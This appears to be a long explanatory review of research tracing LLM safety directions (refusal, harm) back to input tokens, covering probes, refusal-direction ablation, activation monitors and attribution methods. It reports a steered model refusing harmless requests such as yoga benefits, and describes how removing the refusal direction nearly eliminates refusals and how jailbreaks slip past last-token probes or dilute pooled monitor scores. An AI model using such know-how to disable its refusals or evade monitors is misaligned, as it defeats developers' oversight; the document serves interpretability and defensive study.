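# Tracing safety directions in language models back to the input tokens that activate them

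## What is a safety direction, and what does tracing it to tokens mean?

A safety direction is a line through the internal state of a large language model, which consists of the numbers the model computes while it reads a prompt. The model's position along that line correlates with refusal, with how harmful a request is, or with wording typical of a jailbreak (a prompt written to make the model answer a request it would otherwise refuse). Developers train chat models to decline some requests, and that training works through these numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have found that a very simple calculation on these numbers often predicts whether the model will refuse.

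The calculation gives one number for a whole prompt and doesn't show which parts of the prompt produced it. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Its developer would like to know whether the word "kill" caused the refusal. Tracing a safety direction to tokens means working back from the number to the pieces of text responsible for it.

### Tokens, activations and scores

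Software first cuts a prompt into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for every token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what happens next in terms that work on safety directions has largely taken over. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the looked-up vector. The model then passes through its layers, typically a few dozen of them, and in every layer two components add something to the stream. Attention heads read the streams of earlier tokens and write what they find into the stream of the current one. The other component, the MLP, is a small network that works on one position at a time. Neither overwrites the stream. So after any layer, the vector at a position is a plain sum:

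token's own vector + all attention outputs so far + all MLP outputs so far

That sum at one position after one layer is an activation, written *h*. In real models, *h* contains hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers.

A direction *v* is a vector of length 1 with as many entries as the activation *h*. The score of *h* on *v* is their dot product, *h*·*v*, which is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. For example, in a toy model with three numbers per activation and *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), an activation of (2, 1, 5) scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 5 = 2, and an activation of (−1, 0.5, 5) scores −0.2. Changing the third entry from 5 to 500 would not change either score, because *v* has a zero there. In general, the score measures how far an activation extends along *v*, and changes at right angles to *v* don't affect it.

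Because the activation is a sum, the score is a sum too. Each attention head and each MLP contributes the dot product of its output with *v*, and these contributions add up exactly to the score. Much of the work on tracing starts from this fact.

### Where directions come from

The *v* above was arbitrary. Researchers find safety directions in four main ways, and the choice of method matters because directions found by different methods may not lie along the same line, even if they have the same label.

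The simplest method is the difference of means. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at the same layer and position each time, average each set, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. If the harmful average in the toy model were (3, 4, 1) and the harmless one (0, 0, 1), the difference would be (3, 4, 0). Dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), the *v* in the example. The method needs few prompts and no training, but it keeps whatever differs between the two sets, which may include topic or style. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) dealt with this in *Which Words a Model Fears* by appending a harm word such as "bomb", and separately a neutral word such as "garden", to the same prompt, so that whatever the two versions shared would cancel out. They averaged the differences over 96 prompts and 24 word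 pairs.

Another way to find a direction is to train a probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to tell harmful from harmless prompts by their activations. It learns one weight for each entry of the activation, and the list of weights is a direction. Training favours whatever separates the classes, so a probe can ignore a difference that subtracting averages would keep. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on the same data from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and reports different directions. The difference of means reflected the topic of the questions and how current their subject was, while the probe mainly reflected the phrases that open a refusal. However, those refusals were of the "I don't know" kind and may not behave like refusals on safety grounds.

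The gap also looks large for safety prompts. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, studied probes that read 64 dimensions of the activation instead of a single direction, in three models of seven to eight billion parameters. Doda also computed the difference-of-means direction between the harmful and benign prompts in the probes' training set. Only 9 to 13 per cent of that direction's squared length fell inside the 64 dimensions, compared with the under 2 per cent expected by chance in models of this size. The two are therefore related, but most of the difference-of-means direction lies outside the dimensions the probes read.

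Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, looked for directions by comparing a model before and after safety training, rather than by comparing pairs of prompts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse jailbreaks and recorded its activations before and after. Then they fitted a matrix *W* and an offset *b* so that *Wx* + *b* best predicts the new activation from the old activation *x*. If training had changed nothing, *W* would be the identity matrix *I*, which leaves every vector unchanged, so *W* − *I* represents the change apart from the constant offset. A standard decomposition splits this matrix into perpendicular directions, ranked by how much they contribute to the change. The largest, the principal component, predicted refusal well in the later layers, and some of the smaller ones responded to wording such as hypothetical framing.

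Pan and colleagues object to probes because a single probe vector may combine several such features. They acknowledge that their own method can miss a concept that the model already represented before safety training. Training may not need to change that concept, and then it will not appear in *W* − *I*.

The last source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large set. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) looked for features that were active more often on harmful prompts the model refused than on benign prompts it answered. Each of these features is a candidate safety direction. They also averaged the ten best into a single direction and used it to push the model towards refusing.

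With a difference of means or a probe, the researcher decides what to look for by choosing the prompts. A principal component or an SAE feature has no label at first, so the researcher has to work out what it responds to after finding it. Tracing methods exist in large part for this purpose, since the tokens that activate a direction are the obvious place to look.

### The refusal direction

The founding example is the refusal direction, a difference of means computed by subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a candidate direction at every layer and at each of several positions at the end of the prompt. They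 then kept the candidate that worked best on separate validation prompts when they added it to the model's activations or removed it from them.

Adding the direction means shifting activations by the difference vector. In the toy model, this moves an activation at the harmless average, (0, 0, 1), to the harmful average, (3, 4, 1). When Arditi and colleagues did this on 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse them. Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction means setting the activation's score on it to zero and leaving the rest unchanged, so that (2, 1, 5) becomes (0.8, −0.6, 5). This sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests across the models. In Llama 3 8B, the refusal rate fell from 0.95 to 0.01, where any answer containing a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" counted as a refusal.

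These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation would be, because a direction could predict refusal just by tracking something that tends to accompany it. In every model tested, both raising and lowering the score changed what the model did.

The direction may not represent refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues called the name "refusal direction" a functional description and wrote that the directions "could represent other concepts such as 'harm' or 'danger'", or might not be interpretable at all. They also took the direction from four chat models and measured activations along it in the corresponding base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions or to refuse. The activations were already high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones. Since a base model does not refuse, the direction can hardly track a decision to refuse at that stage. Arditi and colleagues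 concluded that safety training repurposes an existing representation.

Later work, including *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) and the study by Joad and colleagues, finds several distinct directions connected with refusal, rather than a single one. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses a difference of means, but it subtracts the average over prompts the model answered from the average over prompts it refused. It therefore compares the model's responses, whereas the earlier method compared kinds of request.

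### Why the score needs tracing

Nearly all of these scores come from the end of the prompt. Before a chat model sees a message, software wraps it in a template of a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Arditi and colleagues took their direction from the last of these tokens in nine of the 13 models, and from a slightly earlier template token in the other four. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for reading there: template tokens carry little content of their own, and the model is about to produce the first token of its answer.

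That choice creates the tracing problem. The template token is identical in every prompt, so its own looked-up vector cannot be the reason one prompt scores 8 and another scores 1. The difference comes entirely from the words of the request, through attention. By the middle layers, dozens of heads have mixed information from all the earlier positions into the vector at the template token, so the score read there reflects the whole prompt.

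Reading activations at a different token does not solve this problem, because it can change what is being measured. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt. At the end of the instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to answer it. At the end of the prompt, a few template tokens later, they clustered by whether the model would refuse. Directions computed at the two positions therefore separate different properties, even though attention gives both positions access to the entire instruction.

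### Three questions about one score

When someone highlights the words of a prompt and says that they "activate" a safety direction, the claim could be any of three.

Tracing could mean finding **where the score is high**. This involves taking the dot product of *v* with the activation at every token, not just the last, and colouring the text by score. The method takes little compute, and the result can be read at a glance.

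Tracing could mean finding **what caused the score at the end**. A token can contribute to that score even if its own score is zero. In the toy model, let the activation at the word "lock" be (0, 0, 5), which scores 0 on *v*. Suppose an attention head at the last position gives this word a weight of 0.4 and turns each unit of the third entry into one unit along *v*. It adds 0.4 × 5 × *v* = (1.2, 1.6, 0) to the final activation, which raises the final score by 2. Colouring each token by its own score would leave "lock" blank. A token may also score high without affecting the final score, if no later head passes that information on.

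Or it could be about **whether the model's behaviour depends on the score**. A probe may pick up something that the model computes but never uses for refusing. The only way to find out is to intervene by changing the score and watching the output, as Arditi and colleagues did. But their interventions don't show which words set the score.

In real models, these questions can have different answers for the same prompt. Doda found jailbreaks on which a probe gave high readings at the words of the harmful request but a low reading at the final token. High readings partway through a prompt did not prove harm either, because they also occurred in safe prompts.

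Zhang and colleagues measured how well a token's score on the direction predicts whether refusal will rise. At the harm word's own token, most of the shift in the activation was specific to that word, and the score hardly predicted a rise in refusal (a rank correlation of about 0.2). At the last two tokens of the prompt, a component shared by the different harm words dominated, and the correlation was 0.65. In Qwen3.5-4B, the one model they analysed in this detail, late MLP layers produced most of that final shift, and direct attention to the harm word contributed about 1 per cent of it. The word's influence must therefore have reached the end of the prompt indirectly, by a route that colouring tokens by score would not show. The direction's effect on behaviour was clearer. Adding it at the end of the prompt raised refusal in all eight models they tested, by 4 to 39 percentage points, while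 random directions of equal length changed refusal by at most 2 points.

Reasoning models complicate tracing further because they write a chain of thought before they answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that removing a refusal direction made four such models refuse less, but it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models and somewhat reduced their general abilities. They also generated several chains of thought for the same prompt and found that whether the model refused often depended on which one it had written. For some prompts in a distilled model (one trained on a larger model's outputs), the first sentence of the reasoning was enough to determine whether the model refused. In such cases, a score read at the end of the prompt is taken before the outcome is determined, and some of the tokens that determine it are ones the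 model generated.

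## What does scoring each token along a direction show?

The simplest way to connect a direction with words is to score every token. For a prompt of *n* tokens this gives *n* numbers,

*s*ₜ = *h*ₜ·*v*

where *h*ₜ is the activation at position *t* after a chosen layer. Shading each word by its score produces a heatmap. Researchers can also score every word in a large collection of texts and list the highest-scoring ones, the direction's top tokens.

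The shading depends on the colour scale as well as on the scores. A common choice is min-max scaling, which sets the lowest score in a prompt to 0 and the highest to 1, with the others spaced proportionally in between. Suppose "kill", "frozen" and "program" score 2.4, 0.6 and 0 in one prompt. After scaling, they become 1, 0.25 and 0. In a question about how to water a frozen fern, "water", "frozen" and "fern" might score 0.08, 0.02 and 0. These also become 1, 0.25 and 0, so "water" is shaded as bright a red as "kill", although it barely activates the direction. Scaling each layer separately causes a similar problem, because a layer where the scores barely vary is shaded as strongly as one where they vary a lot. A fixed scale, set once from a large sample of ordinary text, avoids both problems.

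### Fifty-five probes for harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) used both heatmaps and top-token lists to study harm. They trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of 55 categories of harmful request, such as employment scams and data theft. For each probe, they used ten harmful prompts from its category and ten harmless ones. At each token, the probe took the output of the attention heads and returned a number between 0 and 1.

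The probes had a mean accuracy of 0.90 on held-out data of the same kind, but each was tested on only about two prompts, a tenth of its twenty. Shah and colleagues also tried the probes on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and 100 school maths problems, using the highest output among the 55 probes to classify each prompt. Mean accuracy fell to 0.65, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This should have been an easy distinction, because harmful requests and maths problems differ in topic, style and vocabulary.

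For the top-token lists, they picked the five layers that did best on this second test and scored the words in 300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text snippets from the web. Some of the words fit their category. "Culprit" and "website" are on the list for employment scams, for example, but so are "say", "top" and "high". The lists for tax planning contain "medicines" and "freshly" and hardly anything to do with tax. Three of the lists are worth seeing in full:

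| Category | Layer | Ten highest-scoring words |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 16 | Talal, the, Halifax, security, Fairfield, spokesman, beyond, precise, experience, terrorism |
| Data theft | 19 | the, Fairfield, Talal, Halifax, security, beyond, spokesman, precise, experience, hardware |
| Racial or ethnic hate | 19 | quantify, wants, within, better, Will, statement, terrorism, fortunes, effective, than |

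The weapon and data theft lists share nine of their ten words. The two that differ, "terrorism" and "hardware", fit the categories best. "Talal", "Halifax" and "Fairfield" are names with no evident link to either category. They probably occur only once or twice in 300 short prompts, so their scores would reflect those few sentences more than anything general about the names.

Another result in the same study makes the overlap less surprising. Shah and colleagues found that in every layer but the second-to-last, a single direction was enough to account for 95 per cent of the total squared length of the 55 weight vectors. If the vectors have roughly equal lengths, a typical probe direction lies about 13 degrees from the shared one. The small differences that remain don't group by type of harm either, since clusters of the weight vectors matched the dataset's broader families of harm no better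 than chance. One possible cause is the training set-up, since every probe had to separate its category from the same kind of harmless prompt. The easiest way to do that may be to learn a general contrast between harmful and harmless text, which would be nearly the same for all 55 probes.

The directions for data theft and racial hate nearly coincide, yet their top-ten lists share no words, even though both come from the same layer. Small differences between the weight vectors may be enough to reorder the top ten if activations vary a lot along those differences, or the lists may come from different samples of prompts. Either way, ten words are not a reliable summary of a direction. Changing the layer can matter more than changing the category. The two tax planning lists, from layers 12 and 24, share only "effective" and "warned".

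A list of top tokens also covers just one of the directions that separate harmful from harmless text. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Mean accuracy dropped only from 0.90 to 0.87. The first probe's top tokens don't show which tokens activate this second direction.

Shah and colleagues' heatmaps look more convincing than their top-token lists. On a prompt written to include several kinds of harm, the employment scams probe gave high scores to phrases such as "collect sensitive information". In sampled prompts, the weapon probe gave high scores to "weapons", "chemical" and "attack". But the heatmaps use min-max scaling within each layer, so the highest-scoring word is bright red even if its raw score is low. Shah and colleagues also chose the sampled prompts because they contained words from the top-token lists,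 so the agreement between the heatmaps and the lists is weak evidence. They warn that many high-scoring words are harmless and unrelated to the category, and that the probes may have picked up patterns of usage in the training data.

The shared direction can still affect behaviour in at least one model, even though its top tokens are a poor guide to what it represents. Pushing Llama's activations away from it reduced an automated jailbreak method's success rate from 94 per cent of requests to 50 per cent. The same intervention made no difference in Qwen2 7B, where the method succeeded every time.

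### From token scores to one verdict

A safety monitor has to turn all the token scores into a single decision about the prompt. The rule for doing this is called pooling, and it determines which tokens affect the decision. Most work on the refusal direction reads only the final token, which is a pooling rule that ignores the scores of all the other tokens.

| Rule | Verdict | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
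| Last token | *s*ₙ | Misses evidence that does not reach the end |
| Mean | (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n* | Dilutes a short harmful passage in a long prompt |
| Maximum | the largest *s*ₜ | One stray token can decide |
| Attention | *a*₁*s*₁ + … + *a*ₙ*s*ₙ, with learned weights *a*ₜ that add up to 1 | Depends on where the weights learned to concentrate |

In the attention rule, a second learned vector *q* sets the weights. The pooling step computes *q*·*h*ₜ at each token, exponentiates it, and divides by the sum of these exponentials over all tokens to get the weight *a*ₜ. An attention probe therefore allows two heatmaps, one of the scores *s*ₜ and one of the weights *a*ₜ. Each token contributes *a*ₜ*s*ₜ to the probe's final score, so a token that is bright on one map may contribute little if its value on the other is near zero.

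A made-up example shows the trade-off between the mean and the maximum. Suppose that in a 2,000-token prompt, each token in a 20-token harmful passage scores 5 and every other token scores 0. The mean is 0.05, which is easy to miss, while the maximum is 5. But a harmless chemistry question of the same length would also have a maximum of 5 if a single technical term scored 5, so the maximum can't distinguish the two prompts.

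Both failures occur in practice. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Attention pooling raised too many false alarms on long prompts, and a weighted average could dilute a harmful passage that made up little of the text. They replaced the average with a maximum. In another version, they averaged over windows of ten tokens and took the largest average.

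Doda scored each prompt by its highest probe score at any token. This flagged every jailbreak in all three models, but it also flagged every prompt in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound unsafe. In Llama 3.1 8B, the XSTest prompts' highest scores averaged 0.998, while their last-token scores averaged 0.229. Doda had trained the probes only on last tokens, so scores at other tokens come from activations unlike any in the training data. A heatmap made with such a probe would show at least one high-scoring token in nearly every prompt, harmful or not.

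Doda got better results by using the sequence of activations across the user's message. The method fits one statistical model to harmful prompts and another to harmless ones, then checks which makes a new sequence more likely. In Llama it caught 236 of the 250 jailbreaks that the last-token probe missed, and it flagged 9.5 per cent of XSTest prompts, compared with 23 per cent for the last-token probe. The order and context of the activations evidently hold information that the highest-scoring token alone does not.

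*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) addresses the false alarms that technical vocabulary causes in biology and chemistry. Its probe averages the scores within 16-token stretches, which may overlap, and then averages the eight highest results. In the made-up case above, the harmful passage would score about 4.8 and the lone technical term about 0.3. Training also penalised spiky scores on harmless text. At a threshold that flags 1 per cent of harmless exchanges, the probe caught about 36 per cent more harmful ones than strong earlier designs. It still did worse on long expert conversations full of technical terms, where no single word causes the problem.

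No pooling rule is best for every property. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested six pooling rules for detecting whether a conversation could have serious consequences. Attention, the mean and a related weighted average did best, and the last token did consistently poorly. The maximum came close to the best rules only on one set of medical texts, where specific words may be enough to reveal the stakes.

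Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that whether mean pooling or the last token works better can depend on the behaviour. They measured how often a probe scores a random example of a behaviour above a random counterexample, where 0.5 is chance. For high-stakes conversations, a difference-of-means direction reached 0.74 with mean pooling and 0.69 with the last token. For sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim, it reached 0.80 with mean pooling and 0.88 with the last token. The sycophantic and candid replies in their data share a template and differ mainly in the final word, so averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal from that word.

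### Why a high score need not be about the word

A heatmap can mislead even with an accurate colour scale and a sensible pooling rule. Attention mixes earlier words into each activation, so a score need not reflect the word printed at that position. The probes of Shah and colleagues are an extreme case because their only input is the attention output. When "the" scores 0.94 for weapons, the score reflects what the attention heads gathered at that position, most of which may come from the preceding text.

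Models may collect much of their context at small words. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from the activations at a single token. Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and determiners, such as "the", and worst from nouns. This held across several sizes of model from the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

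They also deleted such tokens from test questions. Removing punctuation lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 0.430 to 0.419, and removing common function words as well lowered it to 0.351. The deletions are weaker evidence than the reconstructions because text without function words is also unlike the models' training data and sometimes loses meaning.

Whether a model relies on punctuation to store context is a separate question, and the answer depends on the model. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models to answer simple logic questions, then set activations to zero, first at only the full stops and question marks and then at every other token. In five of its twelve layers, GPT-2 failed without the punctuation activations but could still answer with only those activations. The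 same was true of one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and of no layer in Gemma.

Neither study looked at safety directions, but both give good reason to doubt that the tokens highlighted in a heatmap are the ones that activate the direction. If a full stop after a harmful sentence scores high, the direction may be responding to the sentence, and deleting the full stop would then miss the cause. The harmful words may score low if the model detects that the request is harmful only after processing the whole sentence. The template tokens where Siu and colleagues look for refusal directions are the clearest case of scores that depend on earlier text, since these tokens are the same in every prompt. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe can also give identical words different scores when only the system instruction before them changes. Finding the words responsible requires following the score back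 through the attention heads, as backward attribution does.

### The words a direction promotes

A list of top tokens is easy to confuse with a logit lens list, which researchers sometimes also use to describe a direction. Top tokens are the input tokens with high scores, while the logit lens lists the tokens that the direction would make more likely in the output.

To choose its next token, a model takes the last activation after the final layer, rescales it, and computes its dot product with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary. A higher result, or logit, makes that token more likely. The logit lens uses the direction *v* in this step in place of an activation. In a toy model that skips the rescaling, let *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the stored vectors for "Sorry" and "Sure" be (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 2). "Sorry" then gets 1.4 and "Sure" gets −0.6, so *v* promotes an apology. This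 calculation doesn't use a prompt, so it can't show which input tokens activate *v*, though "bomb" might be one of them.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (November 2026) applies the lens to a probe direction in the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B. The probe separates 147 questions that the model declined to answer from 402 that it answered wrongly. The ten tokens that the direction promotes most are all forms of "as", including Chinese ones, and the eleventh is "there". The direction promotes "as" because nearly all of the model's replies begin with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023" when it declines. All 147 declined questions concern events after that cutoff, and nearly all questions about such events name a year. A list of input triggers might therefore feature dates rather than the "as" that the lens gives.

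These are the "I don't know" refusals mentioned earlier, not safety refusals. The study did not test whether the two kinds of refusal share a direction, so a safety refusal direction could promote quite different words.

The lens correctly predicted the first word, but that word did not determine the rest of the answer. Pushing the activation along the direction by about nine tenths of the activation's length made 97 per cent of previously wrong answers begin with typical refusal wording, but only 30 per cent went on to decline. The rest continued into an answer. One reply began with "As of 2024" and then named the wrong director for a film. Forcing the reply to start with "As", without changing any activation, produced 37 per cent refusals. In this model, the direction seems to control how the reply opens more than whether the model abstains.

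Other results from the same model show two limits of lens lists. Very different directions can have the same list. The probe direction and an SAE feature that also promotes "as" are 81 degrees apart. A direction can also separate two groups well without promoting any recognisable set of words. The opposite end of the probe direction, which goes with wrong answers, promotes only rare tokens with no common theme, presumably because a wrong answer can start with almost any name.

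A clear list of tokens can also mislead. The lens for another SAE feature gives "Sorry" and "Oops", and the feature was active on 97 per cent of the refusals. But none of the 60 replies generated while pushing along the feature's direction began with either word.

These directions come from the end of the network, where the lens should work best because only the output step remains. Later layers can change the effect of a direction from a middle layer. When Razzhigaev and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B a list of German number words, the lens showed mostly English words in the middle layers, and the correct German words appeared only in later layers.

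## How is a direction's score traced back to earlier tokens?

A token attribution is a number that measures how much a token in the prompt contributed to a chosen score. For a safety direction, that score is usually *s* = *h*·*v* at the last position. Researchers compute attributions by deleting tokens, by taking gradients, or by dividing the score among each layer's inputs, working back layer by layer to the prompt. On the same prompt, one method can indicate that a word raised the score while another indicates that it lowered it.

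Most of the methods come from work on explaining outputs, so they usually start from the logit of the next token, but they can start from an internal number without new mathematics. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, traced a translation model's next word back only as far as its attention heads, and they described their method as relating neurons at any two points in a network. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) starts from the activation of one unit in a network that reads DNA, so nothing after that unit can affect the attributions.

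The result of a trace depends on where it starts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces two numbers back through the same model, a probe's score for a concept and the logit of the next token, and compares the sparse features on the two routes. Switching off features found only on the probe's route lowered the probe's score but mostly left the next token unchanged. Switching off features found only on the logit's route changed the next token in 92 to 100 per cent of cases, with almost no effect on the probe's score. Tracing back from the words "I'm sorry" is therefore a poor way to find which input words produced a direction's score.

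### Leaving out one token at a time

The most direct method is leave-one-out. The researcher deletes token *i*, runs the model again and records the change:

LOO*ᵢ* = *s*(prompt) − *s*(prompt without token *i*)

A positive result means the token raised the score. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) uses this kind of test on output probabilities to find the words that trigger unnecessary refusals. It also uses SHAP, which estimates a token's average effect over many subsets of the other tokens.

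A small example shows how leave-one-out can differ from adding up contributions. Suppose one attention head at the last position reads three tokens, "Imagine", "hack" and "bank", and nothing else affects the score. The head takes a vector from each token, called its value vector, and outputs the weighted average of these vectors. The weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the value vectors score 0.2, 2.0 and 1.0 on the direction. The score is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.90, and each term seems a natural measure of one token's contribution.

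Attention weights must add up to 1, so if "Imagine" is deleted, the other two weights grow from 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. The score becomes 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 1.60, which is 0.70 higher than before, even though "Imagine" had contributed 0.10 to the original sum.

| Token | Attention weight | Score of value vector | Contribution with weights fixed | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagine | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | −0.70 |
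| hack | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| bank | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.90 | −0.20 |

"Imagine" lowers the score because it takes half of the attention and brings very little in return. If *aᵢ* is a token's weight and *sᵢ* the score of its value vector, then for a single head like this one

LOO*ᵢ* = *aᵢ* / (1 − *aᵢ*) × (*sᵢ* − *s*)

Deleting a token therefore raises the score whenever its value vector scores below the current average, here 0.90. Jailbreaks often wrap a short harmful request in a lot of harmless text, which could lower a harm score just by drawing attention away from the request. A map made with fixed attention weights would still show that text as mildly harmful.

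Leave-one-out treats the model as a black box, so two models that compute the same function always get the same attributions. But if a prompt contains both "hack" and "steal", and either is enough to produce a high score, deleting one changes little and both words look unimportant. Deleting a word can also leave a sentence that is ungrammatical or means something else, so the change in score partly reflects the odd new sentence. The attributions also don't add up to the score, as the table shows, so an attribution of 0.47 can't be read as a share of a score of 0.90.

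The method is also slow. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call it computationally prohibitive because it takes one extra run of the model for every token, or 500 extra runs for a 500-token prompt. But scoring an activation takes only a dot product, so the same 500 runs can serve any number of directions at any layer, while the backward methods below need a new backward pass for each direction.

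### Gradients and their baselines

A gradient measures how much the score would change if each number in the input changed slightly. The input here is the list of looked-up token vectors, or embeddings. Gradient × input takes the dot product of each token's embedding *xₜ* with the gradient of the score for that embedding:

*Rₜ* = *xₜ* · ∂*s*/∂*xₜ*

One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the attributions for every token. Each attribution is a linear estimate of how much the score would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero. The estimate would be exact in a linear model, but a language model is far from linear. If a token has pushed some part of the network to its maximum, a slight change to the token has no effect and the gradient is zero, however much the token mattered. Gradients in deep networks are also noisy, and a common remedy is to average them over several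 altered inputs.

Integrated gradients does this systematically. The researcher picks a baseline *x′* that stands for an empty input and moves in a straight line from there to the real input *x*, adding up the gradients along the way. As *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines it, the attribution of the *i*th input number is

IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*s*(*x′* + α(*x* − *x′*))/∂*xᵢ* dα

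A token's attribution is the sum of this quantity over the entries of its embedding. The method can pick up a word's influence early on the path even if the gradient has dropped to zero by the end. A computer approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps bring the error to within about 5 per cent. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which traces concepts inside vision models back to image pixels, uses 50 to 300. Each step needs its own gradient, so the method requires far more computation than gradient × input.

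The extra computation also provides completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the input's score minus the baseline's score. The baseline's score is worth checking for a safety direction, because an activation computed from blank embeddings need not score zero on an arbitrary direction, whereas image classifiers usually give a blank image a score close to zero. If the baseline scores 3 and the prompt scores 8, the attributions add up to 5.

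Choosing the baseline is harder for text than for images. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a zero embedding. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that a model never learns to treat zeros, or padding tokens, as missing information. That paper uses a mask token instead, which works because its model was trained to fill in masked words. Ordinary chat models, which learn to predict the next token, have no equivalent. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) left integrated gradients out of its comparison partly because researchers have no criterion for choosing the baseline without a known right answer.

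A harmless version of the same prompt can also serve as the baseline, but the attributions then miss any influence from the words the two prompts share. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out that an input identical to its baseline always gets an attribution of zero. If "close a frozen program" were the baseline for studying why a model refuses to "kill a frozen program", "kill" would receive the entire difference between the two scores. "Program" would receive nothing, even if the model used it to interpret "kill".

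### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats a direction's score as a fixed amount of "relevance" and passes it backwards one layer at a time, dividing it among each layer's inputs. It needs no baseline prompt or repeated runs. The central rule, called conservation, is that the total relevance should stay the same from layer to layer. If the score is 0.90, the tokens' relevances should also add up to 0.90, apart from the losses described below.

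Conservation alone doesn't determine how to divide the relevance. In a linear layer, each output is a weighted sum of inputs, *zⱼ* = Σ*ᵢ* *xᵢwᵢⱼ*, and the natural choice is to divide relevance in proportion to the terms of that sum. The epsilon rule does this:

*Rᵢ* = Σ*ⱼ* *xᵢwᵢⱼ* / (*zⱼ* + ε·sign(*zⱼ*)) × *Rⱼ*

Suppose an output of 1.0 is the sum of two inputs' contributions, 1.5 and −0.5, and has a relevance of 2. If we ignore ε, the first input gets a relevance of 3 and the second gets −1. The total is still 2, and the negative value marks the input that lowered the output.

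The small number ε keeps relevance scores from becoming very large when the terms nearly cancel. If the terms were 1.5 and −1.49, the output would be 0.01, and without ε a relevance of 1 would be split into 150 and −149. With ε = 0.09, the denominator rises to 0.10 and the inputs get 15 and −14.9. These add up to 0.1, so nine tenths of the relevance is lost. In practice ε is tiny and the loss is usually negligible. Bias terms, the constants that many layers add to their outputs, also absorb relevance, because no input is responsible for them.

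You and colleagues note that LRP gives exactly the same attributions as leave-one-out in a network made only of linear layers without biases. Other operations in a language model make LRP harder to apply. MLPs are still fairly easy to handle. Between their linear layers is a simple function applied to each number separately, so each input receives all the relevance of its output. Attention is harder because it multiplies the attention weights by the value vectors, and both depend on the prompt.

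### Two ways through attention

One option is to treat the attention weights as constants. The head's output is then a linear function of the value vectors, and the epsilon rule passes 0.10, 0.60 and 0.20 back to "Imagine", "hack" and "bank". You et al. call this version CP-LRP. It explains what information the head copied but not why the attention weights had those values, so it can't detect that "Imagine" was drawing attention away from "hack".

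Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) developed rules in *AttnLRP* that also pass relevance through the attention weights. Whenever the model multiplies two numbers, each gets half the relevance. In the example, the value vectors get 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10, and the attention weights get the same amounts, a total of 0.45 for each set.

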